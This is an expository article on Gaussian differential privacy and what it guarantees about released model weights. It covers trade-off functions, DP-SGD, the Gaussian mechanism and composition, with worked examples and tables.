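# Gaussian differential privacy and what it guarantees about released model weights

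## What does differential privacy promise, and how is a model trained under it?

Differential privacy is a mathematical definition of privacy for computations on data about people. Roughly, a computation satisfies it if the published result would be much the same with or without any one person's record. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues introduced it in 2006, in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, for databases that answer statistical questions. Their method calculates how far one record can move the answer, then adds random noise on that scale. Google, Apple, Microsoft and the US Census Bureau have since adopted differential privacy. Gaussian differential privacy (GDP), a later version from Dong, Roth and Su's *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019), measures the same kind of protection with a single number, μ, where a smaller μ means more privacy.

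Data publishers used to protect people by removing their names from a dataset before releasing it, but this repeatedly failed. Dong and colleagues recall that the *New York Times* identified people in AOL's published search logs, and that two researchers did the same with the film ratings Netflix released for a competition. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can also expose training data, even though nobody can read a person's record in them by eye. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) cites a large body of work in which people extracted exact copies of training data from production language models just by querying them. Someone who holds the weights can run the same queries indefinitely.

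### Datasets that differ in one record

A mechanism is a randomised algorithm that takes in a dataset and publishes an output. For example, a mechanism might publish the average cholesterol level of a group plus some noise. In machine learning, the mechanism is usually the whole training run, and its output is the trained weights. The randomness is essential because if a deterministic algorithm gave different answers on two datasets, anyone who knew both datasets could tell from the answer which one was used.

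Differential privacy compares a mechanism's behaviour on neighbouring datasets, which differ in one record. Whoever trains the model decides what counts as a record, such as one training example or everything one user contributed. The choice matters because hiding any single email does little for someone who wrote four hundred of the emails in a training set.

The two datasets can also differ in more than one way. Under the replace-one relation, they have the same size but one record is replaced by another. The US standards agency NIST calls differential privacy under this relation *bounded differential privacy*, and it allows a mechanism to publish the number of records without noise. Under the add/remove relation, which defines NIST's *unbounded differential privacy*, one dataset has a record that the other lacks, so the mechanism must protect the dataset's size too.

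The choice changes the numbers because replacing a record can change a result twice as much as adding or removing one. Pillutla and colleagues explain this with a sum in which every record contributes between −1 and 1. Removing a record changes the sum by at most 1, while replacing a record worth 1 with one worth −1 changes it by 2. The same noise hides the smaller change better, so the same algorithm gets a better privacy figure under add/remove.

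Both relations are valid, but add/remove suits an attacker who wants to learn whether a person is in the data, while replace-one suits an attacker who already knows she is and wants to learn her diagnosis. Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Membership*, warn that most software for private training, including the widely used Opacus library, reports the add/remove figure, which overstates the protection against the second attacker. They fine-tuned image classifiers under differential privacy, using either an original record or a specially built replacement, and tried to tell from the resulting model which one had been used. When each training step drew on a large share of the data, their attacks succeeded more often than the add/remove figure would allow, but stayed within the limit given by the replace-one figure.

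Papers on GDP also differ in how they define neighbouring datasets. Dong and colleagues analysed private training under replace-one, while later work has mostly used add/remove, as *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) points out. A reader comparing privacy figures from two papers first has to check which definition each one uses.

### Epsilon and delta

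The standard definition has two parameters. A mechanism M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

One record can raise the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, plus an additive δ. The two datasets are fixed, and the probabilities come only from the mechanism's randomness. At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.1, so an outcome with a 1% chance on one dataset has at most about a 1.1% chance on the other. The factor is about 2.7 at ε = 1 and nearly 3,000 at ε = 8.

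The allowance δ has to be very small because a mechanism that publishes the entire dataset with probability δ, and otherwise publishes nothing, satisfies the definition with ε = 0. Pradhan and colleagues set δ to 10⁻⁵ in their experiments.

Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so a mechanism with parameters (ε, δ) under the add/remove neighbour relation has at worst (2ε, (1 + e^ε)δ) under the replace-one relation. For example, (1, 10⁻⁵) becomes about (2, 3.7 × 10⁻⁵). This bound holds for any mechanism, and analysing a particular one directly often gives lower values.

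### The same promise as a test

A factor of e^ε is hard to interpret, but the guarantee can be stated more naturally in terms of an attacker. Suppose an attacker has the published output and a particular record, and must declare whether the record was in the data. When the output is a trained model, this task is called membership inference. Two rates describe how well the attacker does. The false positive rate is how often they declare "in" when the record was out, and the true positive rate is how often they declare "in" when it was in.

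The definition limits these rates directly. Let S be the set of outputs on which the attacker declares "in". Then the probability of S with the record present is the true positive rate (TPR), the probability of S without it is the false positive rate (FPR), and the formula above becomes

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

Applying the formula to the opposite declaration, "out", with the two datasets swapped, gives a second limit:

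1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · (1 − TPR) + δ.

When ε = 1 and δ is negligible, an attacker who accepts a 1% false alarm rate can catch at most 2.7% of the records that were in the data. An attacker who accepts a 50% false alarm rate can catch at most 82%, compared with 50% by flipping a coin. At ε = 8, the two inequalities barely limit the attacker, since they allow more than 99.9% of members to be caught with one false alarm per thousand non-members.

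Wasserman and Zhou made this connection in 2010 for the case where δ is zero. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath extended it to any δ in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013). They also proved the converse, that a mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private if every possible test obeys the two limits on every pair of neighbours. The limits on error rates are therefore equivalent to the definition.

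A limit on this test protects more than membership. Su (2024) observes in *A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy* that an attacker who succeeds in any privacy attack learns that one version of the facts is true and another is false. Someone who could recover Alice's diagnosis from a model could also tell a dataset with her true diagnosis from the same dataset with a false one. Those two datasets are replace-one neighbours, so if nobody can tell them apart, the attack on her diagnosis must fail too.

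The attacker in this test is about as strong as an attacker can be. In Su's description, they know the output and its exact probability distribution under both hypotheses. For a training run, that means they know the algorithm, all its settings, the candidate record and every other record in the dataset. They don't know the random noise or which hypothesis is true. The limits hold for every test, including those no computer could carry out, so they don't depend on the attacker's computing power. Real attackers know far less and usually do worse than the limits allow. But assuming such a strong attacker means nobody has to guess what attackers will know ten years after the weights are released.

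### One step of private training

Most neural networks learn by stochastic gradient descent. The program takes a small batch of examples and computes a gradient for each one, which shows how to change the weights to reduce the error on that example. It then averages the gradients, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats the process many times. The danger is that one unusual example can have a very large gradient and a detectable effect on the weights.

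DP-SGD, the standard private version, limits that mark and then covers it with noise. Song, Chaudhuri and Sarwate introduced private gradient descent in 2013, and Abadi and colleagues made it practical for deep networks in 2016 with a better way of adding up the privacy cost. One step goes like this:

1. Draw a random batch. The usual analysis assumes that each record enters the batch independently, with some fixed probability.
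2. Compute each example's gradient separately and clip it: if its length exceeds a limit C, shrink it to length C, and otherwise leave it alone.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.
4. Divide by the expected batch size and move the weights against the result.

As a single formula, with θ for the weights, g for one example's gradient, η for the learning rate and B for the expected batch size:

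θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − (η/B) · [Σ clip(g) + Z], where clip(g) = g · min(1, C/‖g‖) and Z ~ N(0, σ²C²I).

With C = 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size, while one of length 0.3 is unchanged, so no example can add more than length 1 to the sum. If a thousand clipped gradients of length 1 point in roughly the same direction, their sum has a length near 1,000, and noise of standard deviation 1 in that direction barely changes it. But the same noise is as large as the most that any one example can contribute. The model can therefore learn what many examples share while each single example stays hard to detect.

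The number σ is the noise multiplier. Because the noise scales with C, the value of C does not affect the privacy of a step. That privacy depends only on σ and the sampling probability, not on the network's architecture or the content of the data.

After the last step, the developer publishes the weights, which are the mechanism's output. Anything people then do with them, from running the model to probing it for secrets, is computation on that output and cannot weaken the guarantee as long as it makes no further use of the training data.

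Nobody can verify a differential privacy guarantee by inspecting a model's weights, because the definition compares two probability distributions over outputs and a published model is a single draw from one of them. A training run with no noise could in principle produce the same weights as a private one. "This model is differentially private" therefore describes how someone trained the model, and checking it requires the noise multiplier, the sampling scheme, the number of steps and some confidence that the code worked as intended. Pillutla and colleagues add that a proper statement of the guarantee also names the unit of privacy, the neighbour relation and the measure of indistinguishability. Outsiders can attack the training procedure to test whether it leaks more than the developer claims, but a failed attack doesn't prove the claim. These audits can also take a lot of computation. In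 their experiments on real datasets, Pradhan and colleagues trained 2,500 models for each repeat of an audit.

### Why one pair of numbers is not enough

A training run is a long chain of private steps, and a single (ε, δ) pair can't always describe the privacy of the whole chain exactly. Suppose thirty steps each satisfy the definition with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001. Adding these values gives ε = 3 and δ = 0.03 for the chain, which is valid but looser than necessary. Kairouz and colleagues derived the exact worst-case guarantee, a family of pairs that all hold at once. For these thirty steps, there are sixteen pairs. The table shows the highest true positive rate that each of three of them would allow.

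| False positive rate | ε = 3, δ = 0.030 | ε = 1, δ = 0.040 | ε = 0, δ = 0.237 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 3.2% | 4.0% | 23.7% |
| 1% | 23.0% | 6.7% | 24.7% |
| 50% | 97.7% | 83.1% | 73.7% |

Each pair gives the tightest of the three limits in one row and a much looser one in another. Whichever pair a developer reports will therefore understate the protection the mechanism provides, and the error accumulates if the developer uses that pair in a further calculation.

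With Gaussian noise, the problem arises even in a single step of DP-SGD. The step does not satisfy the definition with δ = 0 for any finite ε, and each positive δ has its own smallest ε. This problem partly motivated *Rényi differential privacy*, another rival definition. *Renyi Differential Privacy* (2017) argues that any short list of (ε, δ) pairs leaves open the possibility of a complete loss of privacy, which the Gaussian mechanism itself may not allow.

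Dong and colleagues concluded that (ε, δ)-differential privacy is "mis-parameterized". No choice of the two numbers exactly describes the combined guarantee of a sequence of private steps, and finding the best ε for a given δ is computationally hard in general. They instead used the entire curve of error rates achievable in the attacker's test, which they call the trade-off function. GDP is the case where that function comes from telling apart two bell curves whose centres lie μ apart.

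## How is Gaussian differential privacy defined?

Dong and colleagues defined a general guarantee, f-differential privacy (f-DP), in which any trade-off function can set the limit on the attacker. GDP is the special case that uses one family of these functions, each determined by a value of μ.

### The trade-off function

Write P for the probability distribution of a mechanism's output without the disputed record and Q for its distribution with the record. A test φ assigns to each possible output a probability, between 0 and 1, that the attacker declares "in" after seeing it. The test's false positive rate, which statisticians call the type I error, is the average of φ under P. Its false negative rate, or type II error, is one minus the average of φ under Q:

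α_φ = E_P[φ], β_φ = 1 − E_Q[φ].

An attacker can bring either rate to zero by always giving the same answer, so neither rate means much alone. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Identification, Amplification and Measurement*, describe this as the attacker's dilemma: declaring "in" on more outputs produces more false positives, and declaring it on fewer produces more false negatives. The trade-off function gives the best compromise at every level:

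T(P, Q)(α) = inf { β_φ : α_φ ≤ α }.

The trade-off function at α is the lowest false negative rate that any test with a false positive rate of at most α can reach. A high trade-off curve means that the attacker does badly.

A toy mechanism with three possible outputs shows how to work it out.

| Output | Probability without the record (P) | Probability with the record (Q) | Q divided by P |
|---|---|---|---|
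| high | 20% | 50% | 2.5 |
| middle | 30% | 30% | 1 |
| low | 50% | 20% | 0.4 |

An attacker who tolerates a 20% false positive rate should declare "in" on "high", which detects the record half the time when it is present. At a 50% false positive rate, they can also declare "in" on "middle", which raises detection to 80%. At 10%, they can toss a fair coin on "high" and declare "in" if it lands heads, which detects the record 25% of the time. The trade-off function therefore consists of straight segments joining (0, 1), (0.2, 0.5), (0.5, 0.2) and (1, 0), where the first coordinate is the false positive rate and the second is the false negative rate.

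The attacker here works down the table in order of the last column, called the likelihood ratio. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other rule does better. *Infinitely divisible privacy and beyond I* (Pandey, Maleki and Kulkarni, 2025) gives the best test in full. The attacker declares "in" when the ratio is above some threshold and "out" when it is below. When the ratio equals the threshold, they toss a coin biased so that the false positive rate is exactly α. The lemma makes trade-off functions practical to compute because it replaces a search over every possible test with the choice of one threshold.

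Dong and colleagues proved that a function f from [0, 1] to [0, 1] is the trade-off function of some pair of distributions exactly when it is convex, continuous, non-increasing and never above 1 − α. Most of these conditions follow from simple things an attacker can do:

- An attacker can ignore the output and declare "in" with probability α. This has a false negative rate of 1 − α, so the best test is at least that good.
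- An attacker who may make more false positives can still use any earlier test, so the curve never rises.
- An attacker can toss a coin to choose between two tests. This reaches any point on the straight line between their error rates, so the curve never bulges above such a line, which is what convexity means.

Continuity follows from the other conditions everywhere except at α = 0, where the proof uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

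Conversely, any curve f with these properties has a matching pair of distributions, P and Q. P is uniform on [0, 1]. Q has the cumulative distribution function f(1 − x) for x below 1 and puts the remaining probability, 1 − f(0), on the single value 1. That value has probability zero under P, so an attacker who sees it can be certain that the record was in the data. A curve that starts below 1 therefore describes a mechanism that sometimes reveals a record's presence with certainty.

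All trade-off functions lie between the line 1 − α and the constant zero, the two extremes identified in *Composition Theorems for f-Differential Privacy* (2025). The output contains no information about the record when the function is 1 − α, and an attacker can avoid all mistakes when it is zero.

### From a curve to a guarantee

A mechanism M is f-DP if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets S and S′ and every α between 0 and 1,

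T(M(S), M(S′))(α) ≥ f(α),

where M(S) stands for the distribution of the output on S. If f is the trade-off function of some P and Q, then telling two neighbouring datasets apart from the output is at least as hard as telling P from Q after a single draw. The older (ε, δ) definition is a special case in which f consists of a few straight segments.

Neighbouring datasets have no fixed order, so the requirement applies to S and S′ in both orders. Swapping them swaps the two kinds of error, which reflects the curve across the diagonal where both errors are equal. If a mechanism satisfies f-DP for an asymmetric f, it also satisfies the definition for a symmetric curve, formed by taking the higher of f and its mirror image at each point. Researchers therefore usually work with symmetric curves.

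Nobody has to run this test to establish the guarantee. When a commentator on the paper's 2022 journal version asked about this, Dong, Roth and Su (2021) replied in *Rejoinder* that the test is a thought experiment, which people can analyse mathematically however complicated the algorithm is.

If one mechanism's curve is above another's at every α, it protects better against every attacker. If the curves cross, one mechanism is safer against an attacker who wants very few false positives, and the other is safer against an attacker who accepts many. A whole curve is also awkward to publish as a privacy level, as Liu and colleagues point out. GDP avoids both problems by using a family of curves that never cross and differ in only one number.

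### The Gaussian curve

A mechanism satisfies μ-GDP if it is f-DP with f = G_μ, where G_μ is the trade-off function between N(0,1) and N(μ,1). These are two bell curves with standard deviation 1 and centres μ apart. The attacker sees one number x and must decide which of the two it came from. The formula for G_μ takes five steps:

1. Compute the likelihood ratio. Dividing the density of N(μ,1) at x by the density of N(0,1) at x gives e^(μx − μ²/2). When μ is positive, this grows with x.
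2. Find the best test. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the attacker should declare "in" when the ratio is above a threshold. Because the ratio grows with x, that means declaring "in" when x is above some number t.
3. Compute the false positive rate. Writing Φ for the cumulative distribution function of N(0,1), the chance that a draw from N(0,1) exceeds t is α = 1 − Φ(t).
4. Compute the false negative rate. The chance that a draw from N(μ,1) is at most t is β = Φ(t − μ).
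5. Eliminate t. Step 3 gives t = Φ⁻¹(1 − α), and putting this into step 4 gives

G_μ(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ).

For example, with μ = 1 and a false positive rate of 5%, the threshold is t = 1.645. The false negative rate is Φ(0.645), or about 74%, so the attacker correctly identifies about 26% of the records that were in the data.

Step 2 depends on the shape of the bell curve. For some other kinds of noise, an extremely large x is weaker evidence than a moderately large one, so a single cut-off is not the best test. Dong and colleagues showed that when another distribution replaces the Gaussian, the same formula holds for every size of shift if and only if the logarithm of the noise density is concave. Gaussian and Laplace noise both meet this condition.

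The table shows the highest true positive rate, 1 − G_μ(α), for four values of μ.

| False positive rate | μ = 0 | μ = 0.5 | μ = 1 | μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.8% | 13.8% |
| 1% | 1% | 3.4% | 9.2% | 37.2% |
| 5% | 5% | 12.6% | 26.0% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 21.7% | 38.9% | 76.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 69.1% | 84.1% | 97.7% |

At μ = 0 the two bell curves coincide, and G_μ is the straight line 1 − α, so the attacker can only guess. As μ grows, the curve moves towards the corner where both errors are zero. An attacker who keeps the two error rates equal can get both down to Φ(−μ/2), which is 50% at μ = 0, 40% at μ = 0.5, 31% at μ = 1 and 16% at μ = 2. Dong and colleagues call μ = 0.5 "reasonably private", μ = 1 "borderline private" and μ = 3, where both errors can be about 7%, "basically non-private". These labels are their judgement and don't follow from the mathematics.

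The curve is very steep at its left end. At μ = 1, the true positive rate is about 5 times the false positive rate in the 5% row, 9 times in the 1% row and 18 times in the 0.1% row. The multiple keeps growing as the false positive rate shrinks because the likelihood ratio e^(μx − μ²/2) has no upper limit, so no finite ε with δ = 0 can describe Gaussian noise. At μ = 2, the attacker can flag members at 138 times the rate of non-members in the 0.1% row, so a μ that sounds moderate can still let an attacker identify a few members with high confidence.

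G_μ always starts at 1, so an attacker who allows no false positives never detects that a person's record is in the dataset. GDP therefore rules out a mechanism that publishes the entire dataset with probability δ, because that mechanism's trade-off function starts at 1 − δ.

### Adding Gaussian noise

The simplest way to achieve GDP is to compute a number from the data and add Gaussian noise to it. Let θ(S) be the number, and let Δ be its sensitivity, the largest difference between θ(S) and θ(S′) over all neighbouring datasets. The Gaussian mechanism publishes θ(S) plus a draw from N(0, s²). It satisfies μ-GDP with

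μ = Δ/s.

To see why, take two neighbouring datasets on which θ differs by d. The output follows one of two normal distributions with standard deviation s and means d apart. The attacker can subtract the lower mean and divide by s without losing information, and must then tell N(0,1) from N(d/s, 1). The trade-off function for this pair is therefore exactly G with parameter d/s. Since d is at most Δ, the trade-off function for every pair lies on or above G with parameter Δ/s.

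This value of μ is the smallest possible. If some pair of neighbours differs by the full Δ, the attacker's best error rates on that pair match the Gaussian curve at every α. Many other mechanisms have no single worst pair, because one pair is easiest to tell apart at low false positive rates and another at high ones.

For example, suppose 1,000 people each have a value between 0 and 1, and a researcher publishes the mean. Replacing one person's value moves the mean by at most 1/1,000, so under the replace-one relation Δ = 0.001. Adding noise with standard deviation 0.002 gives μ = 0.001/0.002 = 0.5.

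Suppose an attacker knows everyone's value except Alice's, and knows that hers is either 0 or 1. From the other 999 values, they calculate that the true mean is 0.430 if she has a 0 and 0.431 if she has a 1. They declare "1" only when the published figure is above 0.430 + 1.645 × 0.002, or about 0.4333, which keeps the false positive rate at 5%. If Alice's value is 1, the figure exceeds that threshold 12.6% of the time, which is the highest detection rate any method can achieve at that false positive rate.

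The noise reduces accuracy only slightly here. The published mean is within 0.004 of the true mean about 95% of the time. If half the people have a 0 and half a 1, the ordinary sampling error in a survey of 1,000 people is about 0.016, eight times the standard deviation of the noise. With 2,000 people and the same noise, Δ would halve and μ would fall to 0.25.

The guarantee covers the worst case, and many people get more protection. If the attacker were choosing between 0.4 and 0.6 for Alice's value, the two possible means would be 0.0002 apart. The effective μ would then be 0.1, and at a 5% false positive rate the attacker's true positive rate would be at most 6.1%. But the researcher cannot publish 0.1 as the guarantee for everyone, because somebody else's value might be 0 or 1.

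The same formula works when θ is a list of numbers, such as a gradient. Sensitivity is the largest straight-line distance between θ(S) and θ(S′), and the mechanism adds independent noise with standard deviation s to every coordinate. The number of coordinates does not affect μ, because only the noise along the line through the two possible centres helps to hide which one is real, so the attacker faces the one-dimensional problem again. *Fully Node-Private Gradient Descent* (Bobocea and Smith, 2026) uses this version to train models on data such as emails, where each example concerns two people.

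In the simplest step of DP-SGD, the batch is the whole dataset. Adding or removing a record moves the sum of clipped gradients by at most C, and the noise has standard deviation σC, so the step satisfies μ-GDP with μ = 1/σ. Replacing a record can move the sum by up to 2C, which gives μ = 2/σ. Random batches and repeated steps make the calculation harder.

### Everything the output reveals fits in one Gaussian draw

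Smith and Thakurta (2022), in *Fully Adaptive Composition for Gaussian Differential Privacy*, define μ-GDP without using error rates. Let Z be a draw from N(0,1). A mechanism M satisfies μ-GDP if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′, there is a randomised function F such that

F(Z) has the same distribution as M(D), and F(μ + Z) has the same distribution as M(D′).

A single function can simulate the mechanism on both datasets, and only the mean of its input differs, being 0 for one dataset and μ for the other.

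The toy mechanism with three outputs can be reproduced from a single number z. The output is "high" if z is above 0.84, "low" if z is below 0, and "middle" otherwise. When z comes from N(0,1), these outputs have probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30%, which match the column for P. When z comes from N(0.84, 1), the probabilities are 50%, 20% and 30%, which match Q. The toy mechanism therefore satisfies 0.84-GDP.

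No μ below 0.84 works, because an attacker with a 20% false positive rate can detect the record half the time, which would be impossible if the two bell curves were less than 0.84 apart. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, recommend reporting this minimum, the smallest μ for which G_μ never rises above the mechanism's trade-off function.

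For the noisy mean, when Alice's value is either 0 or 1, F multiplies z by 0.002 and adds 0.430. When her value is either 0.4 or 0.6, F first replaces z with 0.2z + 0.98U, where U is a fresh draw from N(0,1), then multiplies by 0.002 and adds the lower of the two possible means. The extra noise is needed because 0.4 and 0.6 are harder for the attacker to tell apart than μ = 0.5 requires.

When M is a training run, F turns a single number, z, into a complete set of model weights, though nobody would run F in practice. Smith and Thakurta note that F depends on D and D′, so it can have all the shared records built in, along with both versions of the record that differs. But F is the same function whichever dataset the developer used, so the weights can reveal no more about that choice than z does. Bobocea and Smith also take this as their working definition, and call two outputs "μ-close" when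 such a function exists.

Later computation on the output cannot weaken the guarantee, a property called post-processing. If M is f-DP, then so is M followed by any further procedure Proc. The proof considers an attacker who sees only the processed output and has a good test for it. An attacker with the original output could run Proc themselves and then apply the same test, with exactly the same error rates. The best test on the original output is therefore at least as good as the best test on the processed one, so

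T(Proc(P), Proc(Q)) ≥ T(P, Q).

The procedure can be random and use outside information, but fine-tuning a released model on the same private records would need its own privacy analysis.

The statistician David Blackwell proved a converse in 1950. Take any two pairs of distributions, (P, Q) and (P′, Q′). By Blackwell's theorem, the following statements are equivalent:

- T(P, Q) ≤ T(P′, Q′) at every α, so P and Q are at least as easy to tell apart as P′ and Q′ for every kind of attacker.
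- Some randomised procedure turns P into P′ and also turns Q into Q′.

The post-processing proof shows that the second statement implies the first. Surprisingly, a comparison of error rates is enough to guarantee that the procedure exists. When the first pair is N(0,1) and N(μ,1) and the second is M(D) and M(D′), the theorem shows that Smith and Thakurta's definition is equivalent to the original.

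### What the curve contains that other measures do not

Most other versions of differential privacy measure the distance between the two output distributions with a divergence, a formula that returns a single number, such as the total variation distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence or a Rényi divergence. Each of these obeys the data processing inequality, meaning that it never increases when both distributions go through the same procedure. A privacy measure without this property would be of little use, because an attacker could raise the measured leak just by transforming the output. Su gives the Wasserstein distance as an example of an unsuitable measure, since multiplying every output by two doubles it.

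The trade-off function determines every divergence that obeys this inequality. If two pairs of distributions have the same trade-off function, Blackwell's theorem gives one procedure that turns the first pair into the second and another that turns the second into the first. Neither pair's divergence can then be larger than the other's, so the two are equal. Total variation distance, for example, is half the integral of |1 + f′(α)| from 0 to 1, where f′ is the slope of the trade-off function. For the toy mechanism this gives 0.3, which is the largest gap an attacker can achieve between the true and false positive rates.

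Going the other way can lose information. Dong and colleagues compare a pair of Gaussians with a pair of biased coins. For example, suppose one coin lands heads 62.2% of the time and the other 37.8%, so the likelihood ratio is e^0.5 or its inverse, and the Gaussians are N(0, 1) and N(0.5, 1). Every Rényi divergence of order above 1 is at least as large for the Gaussians as for the coins, which suggests that the Gaussians are easier to tell apart.

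That is correct for an attacker who accepts only 1% false positives. Such an attacker can reach a true positive rate of 3.4% with the Gaussians and 1.6% with the coins. But at a false positive rate of 37.8%, the attacker reaches 62.2% with the coins and about 57.5% with the Gaussians. The trade-off functions therefore cross, and this crossing can't be seen from the Rényi divergences, even with all orders taken together. The complete privacy profile, which gives one δ for every ε, does contain the same information as the trade-off function.

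This argument supports f-DP, which keeps the whole curve, more than it supports GDP. A single μ describes Gaussian noise exactly but loses some detail for most other mechanisms, and *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (2026) makes the same point about all one-number measures of privacy. The toy mechanism's smallest valid μ is 0.84, which would allow an attacker with a 10% false positive rate to detect the record 33% of the time, although the true limit is 25%. The guarantee is still valid because a valid μ can only err by overstating the risk, and the closer the mechanism's curve is to a Gaussian one, the smaller the overstatement.

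## How does the privacy loss add up over a training run?

One full-batch step of DP-SGD with a noise multiplier of 10 satisfies 0.1-GDP under add/remove, and an attacker who sees only the result of that step can do little better than guess. But training takes hundreds or thousands of steps, and the attacker can combine the evidence from all of them. Composition means running several mechanisms on the same data and publishing every output.

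A training run is a composition in which each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. For two steps, the combined mechanism is

M(S) = (M₁(S), M₂(S, M₁(S))).

The output of a training run includes every intermediate state of the model. A developer who publishes only the final weights discards the other states. Discarding them is post-processing, so a privacy guarantee for the whole sequence also covers the final weights.

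### Combining two trade-off functions

Suppose the attacker sees two independent outputs. The first follows P without the record and Q with it, and the second follows P′ without it and Q′ with it. The pair then follows the product distribution P × P′ or Q × Q′, and the attacker has to tell these two apart. If f = T(P, Q) and g = T(P′, Q′), Dong and colleagues define the combined trade-off function as

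f ⊗ g = T(P × P′, Q × Q′).

For example, the toy mechanism with three outputs publishes "high" 20% of the time without the record and 50% of the time with it, and "middle" 30% of the time either way. Over two runs, the attacker sees "high" twice with probability 4% without the record and 25% with it, and sees one "high" and one "middle", in either order, with probability 12% without the record and 30% with it. If the attacker declares "in" on these outcomes, the false positive rate is 16% and the true positive rate is 55%. At a 20% false positive rate, the attacker can reach a true positive rate of 59%, compared with 50% from a single run.

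The result of ⊗ depends only on the two curves, and the order of the steps makes no difference. Dong and colleagues proved that if each step i is fᵢ-DP whatever the earlier steps produced, the full T-step run is f₁ ⊗ f₂ ⊗ … ⊗ f_T-DP. The condition has to cover every earlier output because the gradients in training depend on the current weights. No better bound holds in general, so composing the curves loses no information, whereas composing (ε, δ) pairs does. However, a product of thousands of curves is hard to evaluate.

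### Gaussian losses add in squares

For GDP, the product has a simple formula. Suppose step i satisfies μᵢ-GDP. In the worst case, the attacker sees numbers x₁, …, xₙ, where xᵢ is drawn from N(0,1) without the record and from N(μᵢ,1) with it.

1. Multiply the likelihood ratios of the separate steps. The result is exp(Σμᵢxᵢ − ½Σμᵢ²).
2. This depends on the data only through Σμᵢxᵢ, so by the Neyman–Pearson lemma the attacker can ignore everything else.
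3. Write μ for √(Σμᵢ²) and divide the sum by μ. The result has standard deviation 1 in both cases. Its mean is 0 without the record and Σμᵢ²/μ = μ with it.

The attacker is back to telling N(0,1) from N(μ,1), so the whole run satisfies μ-GDP with

μ = √(μ₁² + μ₂² + … + μₙ²).

A hundred releases at μ = 0.1 give a total of μ = √(100 × 0.1²) = 1.0. Adding the values would give 10, which greatly overstates the privacy loss. When the attacker adds up the hundred numbers, the total shifts by 100 × 0.1 = 10, but its standard deviation is also 10, so the shift is only one standard deviation.

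For full-batch DP-SGD under add/remove adjacency, each step has μ = 1/σ, so T steps together have μ = √T/σ. Training for four times as many steps doubles μ unless the developer also doubles σ.

The rule also works when the developer chooses how much noise to use during training. *Individual Privacy Accounting with Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2022) proves that the run satisfies B-GDP as long as the squared μ values can never sum to more than B², even if each μ depends on earlier outputs. The developer can treat B² as a budget and stop training when it runs out.

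### Many small losses approach the Gaussian curve

Long sequences of mechanisms often behave as if they were Gaussian, even though most individual mechanisms are not exactly Gaussian. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio, called the privacy loss, measures how strongly an output indicates that the record was present. Ratios from independent steps multiply, so their logarithms add. The sum of many small independent quantities is usually close to normally distributed, and a normally distributed privacy loss corresponds to a Gaussian trade-off curve.

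Dong and colleagues turned this into a central limit theorem for trade-off functions. It uses three averages of the privacy loss, which can be read from the slope f′ of a symmetric trade-off function:

kl(f) = −∫ log|f′(x)| dx, κ₂(f) = ∫ log²|f′(x)| dx, κ₃(f) = ∫ |log|f′(x)||³ dx,

with every integral running from 0 to 1. The theorem considers a series of ever longer runs, in which the run of length n has trade-off functions fₙ₁, …, fₙₙ. It has four conditions as n grows:

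- The sum of the kl values approaches a finite number K.
- The largest single kl value approaches 0, so no one step dominates.
- The sum of the κ₂ values approaches a finite positive number s².
- The sum of the κ₃ values approaches 0, which rules out rare but large losses.

The combined trade-off function then approaches G_μ with μ = 2K/s, uniformly over all false positive rates. The conditions require each step to become more private as the run gets longer, because repeating the same imperfectly private step indefinitely would leave no privacy.

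Liu and colleagues run a numerical test on 50 mechanisms that each satisfy the older definition with ε = 0.2 and δ = 0. Adding the ε values gives a total of 10, which is almost no guarantee. Each mechanism satisfies 0.2505-GDP, so the sum-of-squares rule gives μ = 1.77. The central limit theorem gives μ = √2, or about 1.414. The smallest valid μ under the exact composition theorem of Kairouz and colleagues is 1.420, so the central limit estimate is very close but slightly too low.

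For a finite run, Dong and colleagues bounded the error with a version of the Berry–Esseen theorem, which limits how far a sum can be from a normal distribution. Let

μ = 2Σkl / √(Σκ₂ − Σkl²) and γ = 0.56 · Σκ̄₃ / (Σκ₂ − Σkl²)^(3/2),

where κ̄₃ is the average cubed distance of the privacy loss from its mean. If γ is below ½, then for every α between γ and 1 − γ,

G_μ(α + γ) − γ ≤ (f₁ ⊗ … ⊗ fₙ)(α) ≤ G_μ(α − γ) + γ.

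For the fifty mechanisms, these formulas give μ = 1.417 and γ = 0.08, which is a wide margin. At a 1% false positive rate, the Gaussian curve allows a true positive rate of about 18%, but the lower bound, which also holds outside the stated range, guarantees only that this rate is at most 61%.

The Berry–Esseen error margin typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so reaching 10⁻⁵, a common choice of δ, would take on the order of ten billion steps. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2022) describes the Berry–Esseen guarantee as "not quite strong enough" to prove a good composition theorem. The actual error can be much smaller. For n identical steps, each with ε = μ/√n and δ = 0, Dong and colleagues proved that the error shrinks like 1/n. With ten steps and μ = 1, they found a gap of less than 0.013 between the exact trade-off curve and its Gaussian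 approximation.

By the theorem, steps with Laplace noise, coin flips or other randomness all lead to the same one-parameter family of Gaussian curves. Combining curves in this family gives another curve in the family, which is not always true of the curves of (ε, δ)-differential privacy.

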